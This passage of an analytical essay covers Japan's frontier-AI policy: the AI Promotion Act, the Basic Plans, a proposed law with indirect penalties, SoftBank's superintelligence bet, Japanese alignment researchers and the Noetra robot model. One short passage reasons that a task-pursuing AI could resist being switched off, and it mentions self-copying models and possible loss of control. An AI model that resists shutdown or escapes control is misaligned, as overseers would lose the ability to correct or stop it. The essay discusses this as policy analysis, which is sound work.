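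Anthropic's Japanese arm disagreed, calling voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supporting clear rules and government supervision for the makers of the most advanced models. The rules would require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that reports under the Hiroshima process count towards these legal requirements. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that if the rules did not reach foreign companies, they would burden only the domestic firms that obeyed them.

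Each company was arguing partly for its own convenience. A developer that already writes risk reports gives up little by supporting a law that requires them. But Google's proposal has a serious weakness for the gravest risks, because a government that learns about a dangerous model only after the damage cannot prevent it. The working group also reported that voluntary cooperation had failed with some AI companies, which it did not name, when the government investigated them under its existing law.

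### Advice, tests and a law without fines

That law is the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. It set up a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister. It also requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan, which is separate from the five-year Basic Plan for science and technology. In its outline of the Act, the Cabinet Office says the law is needed because Japan is behind in AI and many citizens are uneasy about the technology.

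Two articles of Japan's AI law matter most for frontier AI, as 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with public policy. Article 16 tells the government to gather information, analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have violated people's rights or interests, and respond with guidance, advice or "other necessary measures". Neither article carries a penalty. Members of the working group doubted that Article 16 was working fully, and one asked whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm was likely but had not yet happened. Information about a model that can help to make weapons is most useful before the harm happens.

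Companies also have the AI Guidelines for Business, a non-binding document that the communications and economy ministries first issued in 2024. An update is due in March 2027. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), the update will cover robots and AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. The draft lists separate measures for developers, providers and users, such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible and making sure that someone can stop it when it behaves abnormally. For example, an agent that books travel might be allowed to see a customer's calendar but not to withdraw money from their bank account. These are sensible precautions against loss of control, but they work on the scale of a single business, and companies are free to ignore them.

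The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government-backed body founded in 2024, is meant to supply the technical knowledge. It evaluates the safety of AI models and exchanges views with its American and British counterparts. Ministers evidently thought it too weak, since the first AI Basic Plan, of 23 December 2025, called for more staff there, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). Cabinet Office officials held three working-group meetings on the subject in February and March 2026.

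Otherwise, that first plan was mainly about catching up. According to the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the concern was that Japanese people and businesses still made limited use of AI and that delays in development and investment were becoming clear. The plan's remedy was "trustworthy AI", and it aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

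### Claude Mythos and the second plan

The government had intended to update the plan every year, but it published a draft revision after six months. It was concerned about cyberattacks that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos might make possible, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The public had less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that this was far too short for a plan with such wide effects and asked for about a month.

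On 10 July 2026 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the Japan AISI so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI. This implies that the state could not yet evaluate such AI well enough. In the same statement she promised concentrated public and private investment in specialised AI and robots, and an early AI summit in Japan. The Cabinet approved the second AI Basic Plan four days later, as MLex reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

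In the Cabinet Office's draft of 10 July, officials divide the risks into technical, social and security risks. Technical risks include a fault that spreads between systems and causes a large breakdown. Social risks include lost jobs and confusion about who is responsible for an agent's actions. The security risk that most concerns them is an AI agent that finds a weakness in a computer system, plans an attack, carries it out and corrects its own mistakes. They want the Japan AISI to test powerful models for threats to national security, collect reports of incidents and develop technical controls.

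This account of frontier AI is much more specific than anything in the early Society 5.0 literature, though it is mostly about misuse and malfunction. The officials discuss control functions and guardrails, but not the possibility that a capable model might resist them.

They do not use the term Society 5.0 in their analysis of the situation, their principles or their chapters on using, developing and governing AI. What survives is the vocabulary around it. They promise to uphold a "human-centred AI society" and cite the Social Principles of 2019, though they also plan to reconsider those principles for a society built around AI. A footnote gives three versions of human responsibility:

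- **Human in the loop:** a person takes part directly as the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** the AI does the task, and a person designs and monitors the process.
- **Human in the lead:** a person keeps control of decisions and treats the AI as a tool.

These refine the older idea that people set the goals and machines provide the means. The officials describe them as ideas under discussion and do not choose among them. The choice matters because a person who watches a thousand agents from outside the loop may notice a mistake too late to reverse it.

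### A duty with a penalty behind it

The review of the Act began on 28 October 2026, in the working group that later questioned the companies. Its seven members include two academics besides the chair, Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, as well as two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren. The Cabinet Office's officials proposed to confine binding rules to one corner of the field:

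| | Specific grave risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain level of performance | New binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The grave risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction or explosives, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself that causes serious disruption. The last of these means that the drafters of a Japanese law are considering loss of control. *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of Kyodo news agency reporting, also lists out-of-control AI among the threats the government wants to counter.

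On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), takes OpenAI and Anthropic to be the companies it has in view. Put together with the working group's outline of 18 November, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The provider of a powerful model takes safety measures. The model should refuse to explain how to attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and the provider should also prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers unexpectedly, according to IT之家's later summary of Kyodo.
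2. If the AI causes serious harm, the provider reports it. Officials can also demand information.
3. If officials find the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, they issue an order.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, or fails in its duty to report, it faces a penalty.

The working group calls these penalties "indirect". A company whose model helped cause a disaster would escape punishment under this law if it had reported promptly and then followed officials' instructions. This apparent leniency has some merit, because nobody yet knows which safety measures work best, and a company has less reason to hide an accident that does not bring a fine. But how well the system works then depends on whether officials can recognise an inadequate measure, which is why the staffing of the Japan AISI matters so much.

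The working group compared foreign laws, which already have figures where Japan's outline has gaps:

| Rules | Models covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | General-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, which the law presumes to carry systemic risk | 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million |
| Laws in California and some other US states | Foundation models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | $1 million |
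| Japan's outline of 18 November | Models capable of a central role in causing grave harm, with a certain amount of use in Japan | No figure |

Members pointed out that a given ability will require less computing over time, so they want to measure abilities as well. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the proposed penalties at up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, but neither Jiji's report nor the summaries of Kyodo's give such figures. A penalty of 100 million yen would be small for the largest AI developers, which would probably care more about an official order that became public.

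A larger gap is that the outline applies only to companies that provide AI services with users in Japan, whereas a dangerous model might do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it privately. A member of the working group had said that sector laws leave development and experiments unregulated, and members also raised the problem of models whose weights anyone can download and whose maker nobody can identify. The outline solves neither problem. It also rules out restricting AI development as such and keeps the policy of promoting research to make Japan more competitive. If parliament passes the bill, Japan will have binding rules for frontier AI, but they will not slow the AGI race.

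The government has meanwhile continued to remove barriers to AI use. Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December, in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make AI easier to use. The safety bill is a narrow exception to this effort. Ministers want to complete the bill early and send it to parliament, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

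They have moved more slowly on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A panel of 12 experts, also under Shishido, held its first meeting on 24 November and hopes to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). It is currently unclear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible if an agent buys something its user never wanted or fails to cancel a hotel room. The state minister Akihisa Shiozaki told the panel that he did not want "a vacuum of responsibility".

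## From 2024: Japan's own bid for more powerful AI

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Tokyo investment company SoftBank Group, told its shareholders' meeting in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He described ASI as AI 10,000 times as intelligent as a person, and AGI as AI one to ten times as intelligent. He expected ASI within about ten years, and that October he gave the year as 2035.

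Son's figure is hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed unit. A pocket calculator multiplies thousands of times faster than a person, but nobody calls it superintelligent. Engineers therefore can't use the figure to test whether ASI has arrived. The speech was more useful as a guide to where SoftBank would invest.

### Son's bet

SoftBank expected to have invested a total of $64.6 billion in OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, by October 2026, according to RYT9's *ซีอีโอ SoftBank ตั้งเป้าเบอร์ 1 โลกด้าน ASI* (2026), a Thai news report that draws on Kyodo. The company also planned large data centres in the United States and Europe. In 2025 it bought the American chip designer Ampere, and in March 2026 its subsidiary Arm launched a processor called the AGI CPU, according to 金融界's *向ASI狂奔！孙正义：再干15年，目标1000万亿日元* (2026), a Chinese investors' report.

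Son was just as ambitious at the shareholders' meeting of June 2026, where he said he wanted SoftBank to lead the world in AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots. Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reports that he was 68 and hoped to run the company for another 10 to 15 years. He set a target of raising its net assets from 74 trillion yen to 1,000 trillion in 16 years, with ASI as the source of the growth. He called talk of a bubble "blasphemy against AI", according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026).

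Five months later SoftBank announced a loss of 1.1 trillion yen (about $7 billion) for the three months to September, after a profit of 2.5 trillion in the same quarter of 2025. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, adds that its shares had lost about a third of their value in a year. The loss is weak evidence about when ASI will come, because SoftBank's results rise and fall with the value of the companies it owns. But it matters for Son's plan, which depends on investors' patience as well as on the technology.

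Son is in the AGI race, mainly as a backer of an American competitor, OpenAI. If OpenAI wins, SoftBank's shareholders will do well, but the Japanese government will have no more say over the resulting system than it has over OpenAI's models now. Son bases his case on growth and market position rather than Society 5.0, and a human-centred society could at most be a by-product.

### Researchers who expect AGI

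Some Japanese researchers also take AGI seriously, but for them the important question is how people would live with it.

Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning specialist at the University of Tokyo, is the closest of them to the government. In a popular 2015 book, whose title asks whether AI will surpass human beings, he explained that deep learning was a breakthrough because machines were beginning to find for themselves the features of the world that programmers had previously picked out by hand. But he dismissed the idea of AI conquering humanity as a fantasy. He argued that a human being is intelligence plus life, and that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and reproduce, which a machine can lack even if it has intelligence.

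This is a good answer to the films in which a computer wakes up and wants power. It is a weaker answer for a machine that is only trying to finish a task. Such a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. The Hiroshima code's item on models that copy themselves concerns this kind of behaviour.

In 2023 Matsuo became chair of the government's AI strategy council, which later helped shape Japan's preference for guidance over fixed rules. He had joined SoftBank Group's board as an outside director in 2019. He has therefore advised a government with no declared plan for superintelligence and helped oversee a company pursuing it, though neither post proves that he shares Son's forecast.

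Hiroshi Yamakawa, who has worked in Matsuo's laboratory, is less confident about control. He leads the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit organisation that wants to build AGI by imitating how the brain's parts fit together, and hopes that such an AGI would live in harmony with people. More recently he has proposed a research field he calls post-singularity symbiosis. He starts from the possibility that people will be unable to control a superintelligence for ever, and asks how they might still survive and live well. He divides the work into three parts: analysing how a superintelligence would think and act, guiding it towards treating people well, and enhancing people so that they can adapt.

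One objection is that planning for the loss of control could make people less determined to prevent it. Yamakawa's supporters can answer that people can do both, as a town with flood shelters still maintains its sea wall. Timing is a harder problem, because guidance has to work while the machine can still be influenced, and nobody knows how long that would be.

Yamakawa also belongs to the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese non-profit that promotes research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend. In April 2024 it helped hold a technical conference on AI safety in Tokyo. It argues that Japan needs its own alignment researchers, whoever builds the most powerful systems.

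None of these arguments relies on Society 5.0, and Yamakawa's poses a problem for it, because he doubts that people could keep setting the goals once machines were much more capable than people. His third line of work, human enhancement, is also closer to transhumanism than anything in the Hitachi–Tokyo book.

### Society 5.0 "in mind"

The government's own change of direction came on 27 March 2026, when the Cabinet approved the seventh Basic Plan. CSTI mentions Society 5.0 once in the whole document, at the start of a passage on the society that Japan should aim for. The Japanese sentences are very long. Divided up, but otherwise kept close to the original, they come to this:

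- **The country as a whole:** Keeping the earlier Society 5.0 in mind, and considering the changes of the past five years, Japan should become a society with a "strong economy". Science, technology and innovation bring lasting economic development, which makes it possible to push hard for solutions to social problems. As advanced technology spreads, the soft power of trust and order grows into a source of international competitiveness.
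- **A "prosperous, safe and secure society":** New fields such as AI and quantum technology produce results, the economy keeps growing, and growth leads to more innovation. This cycle opens a path to solving social problems, and national security is assured.
- **A society of individual well-being:** People have quality of life, variety, and health of body and mind as well as wealth. Everyone can go on taking part in society with a sense of purpose, and can pursue and achieve well-being in his or her own way.

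The plan keeps Society 5.0 "in mind" but is no longer organised around it. The Cabinet Office originally defined Society 5.0 as a society that would achieve both economic development and the solution of social problems by joining cyberspace and physical space. In the new definition, growth comes first and makes the solutions possible, and the two spaces are no longer mentioned. The sixth plan's "diverse well-being" remains almost unchanged. The sixth plan also promised safety and resilience, but the new definition adds national security, which a footnote extends beyond defence and cyberattacks to energy and food.

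An OECD analyst's summary, *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026), similarly contrasts the sixth plan's social vision with the seventh's emphasis on research strength, growth and economic security. Takaichi did not mention Society 5.0 when she presented the plan. She spoke of a "stronger and more prosperous Japan", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026).

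Further down, the plan keeps parts of the old vision, but as a programme for local government rather than a design for the whole of society. In a passage on smart cities, where the words "human-centred society" appear, CSTI still wants digital twins that combine data across towns and services. It aims to raise the number of local authorities and regions with compatible smart-city services from 80 in 2025 to 180 in 2030.

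The plan does not mention AGI or ASI. On safety, CSTI calls for research to make AI models more transparent and reliable, and for promoting "trustworthy AI" in other countries through the Hiroshima AI Process. It links the second aim to helping Japan's AI industry expand abroad. Its list of the social risks of technology covers jobs, privacy, inequality and ethics. The plan does not discuss loss of control or mention the Japan AISI, both of which the government covers in its separate AI policy.

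### Science as national power

The plan's introduction has a much more anxious tone than the early Society 5.0 literature. CSTI describes advanced science as the front line of fierce competition between states, with prestige and practical advantage at stake, and says the winner may take everything. It wants to lift Japan "to the heights of the world" again.

This is the first Basic Plan to tie science to national security, as JST's *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026) points out. CSTI wants universities and companies to develop technology with both civilian and military uses, and wants researchers to join the defence ministry's basic research without hesitation. Its list of defence technologies includes unmanned and autonomous systems. Seven years earlier, the council behind the Social Principles had debated a ban on military AI.

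The charge of techno-nationalism therefore applies much more strongly to the seventh plan than to the fifth. It is still incomplete, because CSTI blames part of Japan's decline on the habit of doing everything alone, wants more foreign researchers in Japanese laboratories, and plans joint projects with allies and with poorer countries.

The spending targets look enormous:

| Research investment | Target, 2021–2025 | Result | Target, 2026–2030 |
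|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 30 trillion yen | 43.6 trillion yen | 60 trillion yen |
| Public and private together | 120 trillion yen | 86.3 trillion yen after four years | 180 trillion yen |

Part of the increase in government money comes from counting more kinds of funding. Under the old method, the new target is 45 trillion yen, only about 3 per cent more than the government budgeted in the previous five years. The other 15 trillion is to come from sources such as tax breaks for company research, public loans and the returns on a university investment fund. The private sector would have to supply about 120 trillion yen. Combined public and private funding would then have to average 36 trillion a year, up from less than 22 trillion a year between 2021 and 2024. Japan missed the last combined target by a wide margin, so the new one is mostly aspirational.

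The money is meant for more than AI. CSTI lists 17 fields for support, from shipbuilding and farming to hypersonic flight, and picks six as national strategic technologies: AI and advanced robots, quantum technology, semiconductors and communications, biotechnology and health, fusion energy, and space. It does not say how much of the money will go to AI.

The plan's chapter on AI for science comes closest to the work of the leading AI companies. CSTI wants AI to take part in research from forming hypotheses to analyzing results, using AI agents, models trained for science and laboratories that run experiments on their own. It aims to move Japan from tenth to fifth place in the world by the share of research papers that concern AI. The stated purpose is to free researchers for more creative work, which fits the old idea of AI as a means, but a laboratory that forms and tests its own hypotheses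 does much of a scientist's work.

### Ten million robots

Japan's most direct attempt to build a powerful general-purpose model is through a company called Noetra. The government plans a homegrown AI model, with about $6 billion going into it, and 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The robots would work in fields including nursing, food and drink, and elderly care, according to Udinmwen's *Noetra powers Japan's ambitious march toward a robot workforce* (2026).

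Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Telecompaper's *Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda back Japanese multimodal AI model project* reports that its investors include 44 companies and organisations, led by manufacturers. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, built language models at SoftBank before leaving to run the company. In an interview summarised in Stan (2026), *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, he calls the company a last chance for Japan. The economy ministry has pledged 387.3 billion yen, and its support could reach 1 trillion yen.

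Noetra plans to release its first model in the 2026 fiscal year and then teach it to handle images and sound, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the launch. By 2030, Noetra aims to have a "brain" that can understand, predict and reproduce the complexity of the real world, so that a machine can decide for itself what to do in different workplaces. Engineers call this physical AI because the software acts through a robot or a vehicle.

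Robots are a shrewd choice for Japan. American and Chinese companies are far ahead in language models and have far more money, but a robot has to learn how a part slips or a weld fails, and much of that knowledge is in the records of Japanese factories. At the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, called those records a national treasure, though he has a financial interest in the project, which plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's latest Rubin chips. Noetra's partners could train AI on the records inside Japan without handing trade secrets to a foreign company.

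Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds and runs itself to depend less on foreign suppliers. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) presents Noetra as part of Japan's effort to develop it. Japan would own the model, the data and the computing centre, which is due to open in Sakai, near Osaka, in 2028. But it would still need an American company for the next generation of chips, and this is the weak point in its claim to independence.

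The robots would ease the shortage of workers, which was also an aim of Society 5.0. But funding has shifted from the Moonshot vision of people working through avatars to autonomous machines. The government also wants Japan to have more than 30 per cent of a world robot market that it expects to be worth 60 trillion yen in 2040.

### Third behind the United States and China

On 25 November 2026 the government showed the ruling Liberal Democratic Party an outline of the economic security sections of its three main national security documents, which it plans to revise by the end of the year. According to the Jiji Press article *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), Japan will declare its aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The outline includes plans to rely less on other countries' AI, invest heavily in automated driving and physical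 AI, and gain a technological lead that would make Japan indispensable to other countries.

Anyone who thinks that Japan has joined the AGI race can point to this ranking, CSTI's language about winners and the public money for Noetra. The difference between a robot model and AGI is also smaller than it looks, because a machine that could both nurse a patient and run a kitchen would need much of the general understanding that AGI researchers are trying to achieve.

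Japan could also be drawn into the AGI race without ever having chosen AGI as a goal. A homegrown model protects Japan only if it is good enough to replace a foreign one, so Japan has to spend more to stay independent each time the American and Chinese models improve.

The official documents better fit another reading, in which Japan wants independence and useful robots. The seventh Basic Plan, Takaichi's statement on it and the reported outline of the security documents contain no AGI goal. The government has also said in advance that it will come after two other countries, so it is not trying to be first. The Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Paper 2.0, published in May 2026, calls for "AI sovereignty", which News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* describes as a middle course between relying on foreign companies and building everything at home. Japan would keep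 the power to decide on critical AI technology, data and infrastructure while continuing to work with others.

Japan could also become indispensable without building the most intelligent machine, by being the best at something else that other countries must buy. If foreign factories cannot run without Japanese robots, for example, other governments have a reason not to cut Japan off from chips or models.

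This reading has its limits. The new security documents are not finished, and leaving AGI out of a plan is different from deciding against it. No Japanese plan sets a capability level at which Noetra should stop. The plans also do not restrain Son, whose company has invested more than ten times as much in OpenAI as the government intends to spend on its own model.
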